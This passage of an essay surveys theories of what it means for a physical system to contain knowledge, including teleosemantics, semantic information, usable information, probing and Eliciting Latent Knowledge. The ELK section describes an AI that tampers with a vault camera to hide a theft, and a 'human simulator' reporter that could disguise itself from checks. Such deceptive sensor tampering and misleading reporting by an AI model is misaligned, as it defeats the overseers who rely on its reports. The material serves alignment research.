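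Another comment tried to include the reader in the definition. A chart contains knowledge of a coast that is accessible to a helmsman to the extent that he can fit his steering to the coast by looking only at the chart. The commenter also gave conditions for when the helmsman is actually using that knowledge. Changing the chart must change his steering, and the chart must let him reach his destination from a wider range of starting conditions. Seeing the coast itself must help him little if he has the chart but a lot if he doesn't. An unread chart then counts if he could use it after some small change, such as putting it on his ship. The commenter saw that this does not work for a helmsman on the other side of the world who has no reason to visit the coast, because his goal would have to change too.

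Charlie Steiner replied to Flint that we call the chart knowledge because we expect maps to have readers, even before we see anyone use a particular one. Steiner expected that trying to predict this from the chart's atoms, without also modelling who was around to read it, would give odd results. This plausibly explains why the sunken chart seems different from a rock. But it makes knowledge depend on the surroundings, so the same chart could be knowledge or not depending on where it is. To apply this explanation to the shipping container, the examiner would first have to find the readers, which is close to the problem Flint hoped a theory of knowledge would solve.

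In another reply to Flint, John Wentworth offered a model from economics. The agent chooses an action for every possible world, rather than choosing actions based on its information as in the usual picture, and lack of information constrains it to act the same way in worlds it cannot tell apart. His example is a medieval smith who would like to treat iron differently depending on its composition. If there are two kinds of iron and two treatments, a smith who cannot tell the kinds apart has two possible plans, because he must use the same treatment for both. With a piece of paper whose markings depend on the composition, he has four, because he can choose a treatment for each kind.

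The paper gives the smith the two extra plans whether or not he ever uses them. Likewise, a chart gives a crew more possible plans until the ship sinks, so Wentworth's model handles unused knowledge better than the kidnapping test does. But the model requires an agent with a list of available actions. It also does not distinguish a chart from a disk of raw recordings, since the recordings also differ from world to world.

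Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, suggested starting with much simpler definitions and building up. At the lowest level, an object knows about something if the two have mutual information, so even the rock has some knowledge. Demski then adds know-how, the ability to take part successfully in some pattern, as a screw does in a threaded hole of the right size. An object learns, relative to a goal, if experience tends to increase the range of situations in which it meets that goal. Information is accessible relative to the goal if it contributes to this learning. The information in a chart could then be accessible relative to the goal of reaching a harbour, while the information in the marks on a computer's case would not be.

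Flint liked the simplicity of this plan but replied that Demski now had to define "goal". Without some restriction on goals, the plan would again attribute knowledge to things it was meant to exclude. For example, the goal could be for most of the marks on the case to lean towards the shelf where the object is. Light from the object makes the case much more likely to meet this goal, so the case would count as having learned.

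Goals are easy enough to define formally, but it is difficult to say which goal a given system has. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a goal as a set of states to reach now, at the next step or eventually, and combine such goals into sequences and alternatives. They give the agent its goal as an input. Virgo and colleagues treat the goal as something the observer imposes on the system, rather than a physical property of it.

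If an agent does accept goals, an examiner can look for unused knowledge by changing the goal instead of the environment. Richens and colleagues offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Its first action indicates which goal is easier to achieve, and from enough such choices they can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. Their estimate P̂ satisfies

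|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the greatest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for n = 51 and about 0.05 for n = 201. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have such a model.

This supports Flint's hypothesis that wide-ranging power requires knowledge, and later work reaches similar results under weaker assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that good average performance on suitable prediction tasks requires an agent to keep predictive information in memory. These results do not apply to the sunken chart, which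 has no policy to query, or to a system whose goals the examiner cannot set.

### What the chart was made to match

Teleosemantics, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, explains meaning by purpose, so on this view the chart can be about something before anyone reads it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that the content of a mental representation depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. These functions are usually what natural selection, or a similar process, selected the systems for. A frog snaps at small dark spots because such spots were usually flies in its ancestors' environment. On this view, its response to a spot is about flies.

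Demski later adopted a broader version in which a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect. The sunken chart fits this well because the cartographer kept correcting it to match the coast, and the shipwreck does not change that. This version also explains why the chart is about the coast and not the reverse, which mutual information cannot explain because it is symmetric. It excludes the marks on the computer's case because nobody adjusted them to match anything.

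Flint objected that finding out what something refers to would require examining whoever did the optimising. For example, following how the concept "thermodynamics" changed over time may not be enough to work out what it refers to. One may also need to know the goals of the people who changed it. Understanding their minds would require understanding the concepts in them, which would require understanding the minds that shaped those concepts, and so on.

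The regress can stop, because natural selection optimises things without having a mind. But an examiner may then have to trace a very long history, whereas Flint wanted to examine a physical system without being told where its parts came from. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* discusses the standard example of this difficulty, Swampman, a being that forms by chance and is physically identical to a person. Nothing has optimised Swampman's thoughts to match the world, so on a strictly historical account they have no content. This is the wrong result for someone worried about what a machine might do, because Swampman could do everything that the person could do.

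In the discussion of *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part I*, one commenter defines error through prediction, without appealing to history. On this definition, someone who takes a cow for a horse at night is mistaken if they confidently expect to see a horse when they turn on a light. This works for a system that makes predictions, but a chart makes none until somebody reads it.

Teleosemantics also fails to separate models from recordings, because it covers what a record is about but not whether anyone can act on it. Engineers design a camera so that its images match the scene in front of it, so by this account the data recorder's files are about the racecourse just as the chart is about the coast.

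### Information a system needs in order to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, wanted a definition that did not depend on history and applied to any physical system. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for its continued existence. To measure it, they scramble the correlations between the two and see what happens to the system's viability V, its "degree of existence", after a time τ:

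ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

They mostly use V = −H(X), where H(X) is the entropy of the system's state at time τ. They do so because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a system with high entropy is unlikely to be alive. Low entropy is necessary for survival but not sufficient.

Their examples are close to Flint's kidnappings. Swapping rocks between fields does not make them crumble any faster over a year, so the rocks' information has almost no value. Hurricanes moved to other warm seas are about as likely to survive the next hour. But a bird that remembers where it has hidden food is more likely to die if moved to a random forest. The value can also be negative, as for a bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. The measure therefore handles systems that act wrongly on what they sense better than the kidnapping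 test does.

The amount of semantic information is the least mutual information that can remain without any loss of viability. In one of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's models, an agent starts in the middle of five places in a row and has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information, which tell it which place contains food. The agent can eat food that is one place away, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places. These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the agent needs 1.37 bits, and the rest of the information is meaningless to it.

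In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023), Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated forager that uses up fuel and steers towards food when its sensor detects some. They added noise to the sensor and simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels. Noise up to a critical level had little or no effect on how long the forager lived, but beyond that level its expected lifetime fell sharply. A perfect sensor would supply infinitely many bits about the food's direction, so nearly all of them are unnecessary.

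This approach handles several of the earlier examples. Scrambling the marks on a computer's case does not shorten the life of the case, and scrambling the data recorder's files does not affect the wall-bumping kart. The approach can also handle the drained battery. Suppose half the karts are on steep courses with empty batteries and would fail on any course, while the other half are on flat courses with full batteries and would run on any course. If we shuffle the karts among the courses, half of them still run, so the value is zero. A general skill also scores zero instead of less than zero, but the approach still doesn't count it as knowledge.

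The approach still depends on the examiner's choices. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function, although they hope that it may be possible to derive one objectively. Sowinski and colleagues instead describe viability as endogenous, meaning that it comes from within the system, and the review *The Physics of Life* (2025) calls it an emergent property of the system's dynamics. The result also depends on the timescale, the initial probabilities and the boundary between system and environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest searching for the choices that give the most semantic information, which might pick out agents automatically. This is very close to what Flint hoped to do with knowledge, but they left it for future work.

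The sunken chart remains a problem. The ship sinks whether or not the chart matches the coast, so scrambling the match makes no difference and the chart contains no semantic information. The robot vacuum is a more serious problem for Flint's purposes. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) extends the approach to computation, measuring a computation's value by how much it increases an agent's viability. The night the vacuum spends turning video into a model could then have value. But if the detailed model of its owners makes no difference to whether the vacuum keeps running, the model has no value on this measure, and Flint would still want to switch the machine off.

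## Reading knowledge out of a system, including an AI system

An examiner who finds a record in the shipping container still has to work out how to read it. Flint discussed this problem in *The inescapability of knowledge* (2021), which he published the day after the series ended.

### Textbooks, rocks and readers

A chemistry textbook cannot answer questions, yet few people would say that it contains no knowledge. Flint uses this example against the view that knowledge requires the ability to make predictions as well as a match with the world. The textbook could meet that requirement if it were counted together with a decoder, which is whatever turns a physical record into answers or predictions. But a superintelligent decoder might work out chemistry from an ordinary rock, and then the rock would contain as much knowledge as the textbook.

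Flint illustrates the problem with an alien artifact that contains a theory of spaceship design. Its makers wanted any intelligent species to understand it, so it starts with simple pictures, uses them to explain how to read a more finely printed section, and so on up to the theory. He compares it with a data recorder that has drifted through space and stored enough sensor data for a sufficiently intelligent mind to derive the same theory. The recorder probably matches the world in more detail, since it also has data on particular stars and planets. Neither object can predict anything by itself, and a sufficiently intelligent reader could make the same predictions from either.

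Flint raises two objections to the natural answer that knowledge is relative to a recipient, so that the artifact contains knowledge for us and the recorder does not. First, people could probably decode the recorder too, given enough time. Second, he asks whether this answer implies that there is no objective difference between a painstakingly accurate history of a battle and a book of careless stories about it.

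Neither objection is decisive. If people needed a year to understand the artifact and ten thousand years to get the same theory out of the recorder, the two objects would differ greatly in how much work they require from the reader. As for the history books, something can depend on the reader without being a matter of opinion, just as whether a key fits depends on the lock but is still a fact.

Flint comes close to this view when he says that human knowledge seems to be evidence organised and compressed into a form useful for planning. The recorder has the evidence but not the organisation, so measuring how much work a decoder still has to do might distinguish the recorder from the artifact.

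### Charging for the decoder's work

Chris Leong proposed one way to do this after Flint had answered his earlier suggestion with the example of a random string. The examiner assigns points for importance to each string worth recovering from a record, then divides the total by the length of the shortest decoder that recovers the strings. Leong recognized that somebody would have to assign the points, and doubted that knowledge can be defined well without reference to goals.

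Chloe Thompson's measure, K(x) − K(x | r), requires no points, because it depends only on the length of the shortest program that produces the fact x with and without the record r. Thompson wanted to count only the difficulty of extracting an answer and to ignore physical obstacles, such as a map being locked in a safe. For example, finding where a left turn leads takes a longer program from a go-kart's sensor readings than from a map.

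But program length doesn't account for running time, as Thompson noticed. Suppose a ship carries an encrypted chart and has left the 128-bit key ashore. A short program can try every key until the result looks like a coastline, so K(x | r) is small. But a computer testing a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Similarly, a short program could decode the rock but take too long to be useful.

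The measure also scores knowledge of general laws too low. If the facts of chemistry follow from a few equations, a short program can generate them without consulting any record, so K(x) is small. The textbook's score can hardly exceed K(x), and a copy of a long table of random numbers would score higher. The measure could count the decoder's running time as well as its length, but someone would then have to decide how much extra length is equivalent to an extra hour.

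In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues took a different approach in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They specify what the reader can do and ask how well such a reader could predict. As Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) restate the definition in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, it starts with a set V of prediction rules available to the reader:

H_V(X) = the lowest average of −log₂ q(x) that any rule q in V can achieve

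I_V(Y → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | Y)

Here X is what the reader wants to know, Y is the record, and q(x) is the probability the rule assigns to the true answer. H_V(X | Y) is the same average when the rules may also use Y. The difference between the two averages is the usable information, in bits.

A small encrypted chart shows how this works. A navigator wants to know whether a channel is to the left or right of a rock, and both are equally likely. The chart-maker uses a one-time pad and writes both the coded bit and the key bit on the paper, so the channel is on the left if the bits are the same and on the right if they differ. Suppose the navigator's rules can use only one mark at a time. Either bit alone leaves the chances even, so

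I_V = 1 − 1 = 0

If someone now compares the bits and writes the result as a single mark, the same navigator can read off the answer, and

I_V = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The paper had 1 bit of mutual information with the channel all along. The computation made that information usable without adding to it.

This also gives the right answer for Flint's data recorder. Turning a month of video into a model cannot add mutual information, but it can give a simple planner information it can use. But the definition has to specify a reader, because if V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information, and the rock again contains as much as the textbook.

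Pimentel and Cotterell also take account of what the reader believes and how much data the reader has seen. In one of their examples, two things are unrelated but the reader expects them to match. Suppose someone draws charts by tossing a coin, and a trusting sailor gives a probability of 2/3 to the channel being where the chart shows it. By the sailor's own beliefs, the chart reduces uncertainty by 0.08 bits. Given where channels really are, however, the chart raises the sailor's average surprise from 1 bit to about 1.085 bits, so its value is −0.085 bits. This is a good answer to Flint's question about the two histories, because it shows that the careless one can leave a trusting reader worse off, whatever the reader thinks of it.

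It also suggests that the artifact is special because it would be useful to a very wide range of readers, including fairly weak ones, whereas only very powerful readers could get the theory out of the recorder. This difference would be objective, but the examiner of the shipping container would have to decide which readers to consider, because nothing in the container's physics specifies them.

### Asking a predictor what it knows

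With an AI system, the record is a trained network and the reader is a person who wants answers in ordinary language. Five months after Flint's essay, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem of getting such answers. Christiano and Xu worked at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that Christiano founded, and Ajeya Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

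In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor receives the camera's view so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system looks for plans whose videos they will like. But a plan could let a thief take the diamond while making the camera show it still in place. The predictor can forecast this false picture accurately, so it seems to know about the tampering, but the video doesn't reveal it.

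The researchers therefore want to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. The reporter might become a direct translator, which converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. Or the reporter might become a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers throughout training and differ only when something happens that people cannot detect.

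Training may even favour the simulator. The training answers come from people, so if people ever make a mistake, the simulator copies it and scores better than the translator. Choosing the simplest reporter may not help either. Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who live in a Game of Life and can see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. These people recognise one kind of object as a count of five that moves diagonally. The predictor represents individual cells, so a direct translator has to contain the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object. A human simulator needs only the rules people expect objects to follow. As the patterns get larger, the translator's length grows in proportion, while the simulator's grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the simulator is both shorter and faster.

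This is a problem for any attempt to find knowledge by penalizing a decoder's length or running time. Such a penalty excludes far-fetched readings of a rock, but here it could select a decoder that reads the wrong thing.

Another idea is to look for signs that the reporter is reasoning from the video. Suppose that, for plans with some innocent-looking feature, the predictor gives a 49% chance that the camera is compromised and a 1% chance that the vault really stops the thief. People notice the feature but think both chances are 1%. About half of the predicted videos will show a safe diamond. A human simulator treats the two explanations as equally likely, so it reports tampering in about a quarter of all cases, a successful defence in another quarter, and almost never both. Independent events with those frequencies would occur together in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports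 the two events as independent, with their true probabilities, so training could penalise reporters that almost never report both. But a more elaborate bad reporter could detect where such patterns would arise and adjust its answers to hide them.

A reporter's answers can also depend on the predictor's state without reporting anything the predictor knows. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers change when that state changes. A reporter could pass this test by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would think consistent with the video.

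Christiano and colleagues do not formally define "know". They leave the final decision to human judgment and say that the methods they examine fail in cases where there is little doubt about what the predictor knows. This is reasonable for counterexamples, but anyone claiming that a method always works would have to say what it is supposed to recover.

Christiano and colleagues also limit the problem to questions that already have a clear meaning for people. Even these can be difficult to translate. In one example, the AI system knows that viruses cause flu, while people blame miasma, or bad air. If ten people catch flu at a party, the reporter should say miasma was present, because people use the word for whatever makes guests fall ill together. If a terrorist poisoned the guests, it should say there was no miasma, even though the symptoms would look the same to people. Christiano and colleagues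 would not treat a wrong answer here as a serious failure, because the human idea of miasma is too vague.

### Going beyond the cases people can check

In *Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022), Flint and his co-authors asked whether any automatic method could find a trustworthy translator. Ontology identification means matching the concepts in an AI system's model of the world to human ones. Their method starts with a set of easy cases, all of which people can label correctly. The translator it finds must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and must correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

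Flint and his co-authors point out that a method meeting these modest-looking conditions could be repeated. Every new "yes" is certain to be right, so researchers can add it to the training data. They then train another predictor on the larger set, find another reporter and add its answers too. If they can always find a predictor that computes something useful about the remaining cases, the process will continue until it has covered them all. A small set of easy examples could then settle questions that nobody could have answered at the start.

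Flint and his co-authors find this hard to believe because extending a concept to unfamiliar cases often depends on what people want it for. The organisers of a paragliding event had divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. Either classification fitted the facts, so the organisers chose according to their purposes. The original examples contained only factual answers, so it is unclear how a machine could learn those purposes from them.

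Several readers thought the argument assumed too much. One pointed out that making progress at every step does not guarantee reaching the end. In the post's other example, a reporter that decides whether Hungarian essays are about astrology could improve forever by learning each time to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay, without learning anything about the difficult essays. The reply was that the condition might have to require solving some percentage of the remaining cases.

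Another objection was that repetition cannot create evidence. A reporter is never completely certain, and if each new label independently has a 99% chance of being right, there is only a 37% chance that a hundred new labels are all right. The reply suggested combining reporters trained on different sensors, but a reader answered that their mistakes might still be correlated. Flint's side also argued that the repeated steps might only be a slow way of extracting what the original examples already implied. That is possible, but it doesn't settle the main dispute, which is how much a small set of examples can imply.

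Another objection is that the argument starts with questions that have objective answers in every case considered, but the worry about purposes comes from cases where a question's meaning is unclear. If the method is allowed to answer "ambiguous" in those cases, it can still help to choose plans that keep the diamond unambiguously safe.

Flint's side replied that recognising the unclear cases also takes knowledge of human purposes. Suppose a plan turns a diamond into its exact mirror image. The diamond's owner would not care. If robotic surgery did the same to a dog, every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth. Someone who didn't know this would label the dog healthy. A reporter would have to know why people care about dogs to see that the change matters for the dog but not for the diamond.

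The argument gives some support to Leong's doubt about knowledge independent of goals, because a decoder may have to follow human purposes as well as the facts whenever it applies a human concept to something new. It does not prove that a safe translator is impossible, and Flint and his co-authors say they did not find a proof of this.

### Probes and the work they do

Researchers often test what a network represents by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). For a language model, the fact might be whether a word is a noun or a verb. Even if the probe does well, the network may not know the answer.

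But a probe is also a decoder, and a powerful one may compute an answer that the network never computed. Suppose a network stores the coded bit and the key bit from the navigator's chart without ever comparing them. A probe that only adds up weighted activations can be right about the channel for at most three of the four possible combinations of bits. A slightly larger probe can learn to compare the two stored bits and be right for all four.

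Pimentel and Cotterell describe an extreme form of this problem. Earlier work by Pimentel and others treated probing as estimating mutual information. Under mild conditions, a model's representation of a sentence has exactly as much mutual information with any grammatical fact as the sentence itself does. Given unlimited data and computing power, there would be no reason to probe the model rather than the original sentence.

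Their solution is to limit the number of examples the probe learns from and measure how its predictions improve as it gets more. They tried this on parts of speech and on the grammatical relations between words. With very few examples, representations from BERT, an early large language model, gave the probe less usable information than a simple categorical distribution did, because BERT's representations have so many dimensions that the probe fitted accidental features of the examples. With plentiful English data, a related model called ALBERT made more information available than the other language models tested. These results show how easily a learner can extract grammar from a representation, but they do not establish whether the model relies on that grammar when it processes a sentence.

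The same issue affects attempts to understand a network by examining its parts. Christiano and colleagues think a question is fairly easy to answer if a single neuron, one of the network's basic units, represents the answer, although even then the neuron might represent what a person would think the answer is. Questions are harder when a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's state, perhaps more complicated than the network itself. A reporter or a researcher could then easily supply the structure they were meant to find in the network.

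### Knowledge that a model uses

One way to exclude invented structure is to require that the model itself use the information. In a talk also called *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano described latent knowledge as whatever a system learns about the world because it helps achieve a low loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. For example, a video model might work out the positions and speeds of objects because it needs them to predict the next frame.

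In an online discussion, one of the writers of *Eliciting latent knowledge* gave a similar informal test, under which a model knows the value of something only if it behaves differently depending on that value, and does so to get a lower loss. By this test, the network that stored the two bits without comparing them does not know where the channel is, even if a probe can extract that information. A researcher could look for such knowledge by changing an internal value and checking whether the model's predictions change as expected.

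This is close to Flint's fourth definition, which also identifies knowledge by its effect on what a system does, but it avoids some of that definition's problems. A satellite tracker locked on to the wrong position scores highly on the kidnapping test. Under the newer test, its mistaken estimate would not count as knowledge, because relying on it makes the results worse. Skills that help everywhere, such as a go-kart's knowledge of how its tyres grip, would count because they reduce errors on every course. The examiner also does not have to guess the system's goal, since the engineers chose the loss.

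Requiring that a system use its knowledge might also limit how complex a decoder has to be. The same writer hoped that a decoder need not be much more complex than the part of the predictor that uses the knowledge, plus an amount that depends only on how people think. A superintelligence deriving chemistry from a rock would far exceed any such limit, because the rock does not use chemical theory.

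The writer conceded that the test is not well defined and called this the main way in which the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is not well defined. The test also relies on facts that Flint wanted to do without, since deciding which of a system's internal values are useful requires knowing what the system was trained to do. Like the fourth definition, it misses knowledge that has no effect yet. For example, a robot vacuum might have a model of its owners that never changes how it cleans, although a small change to the software might put the model to use.
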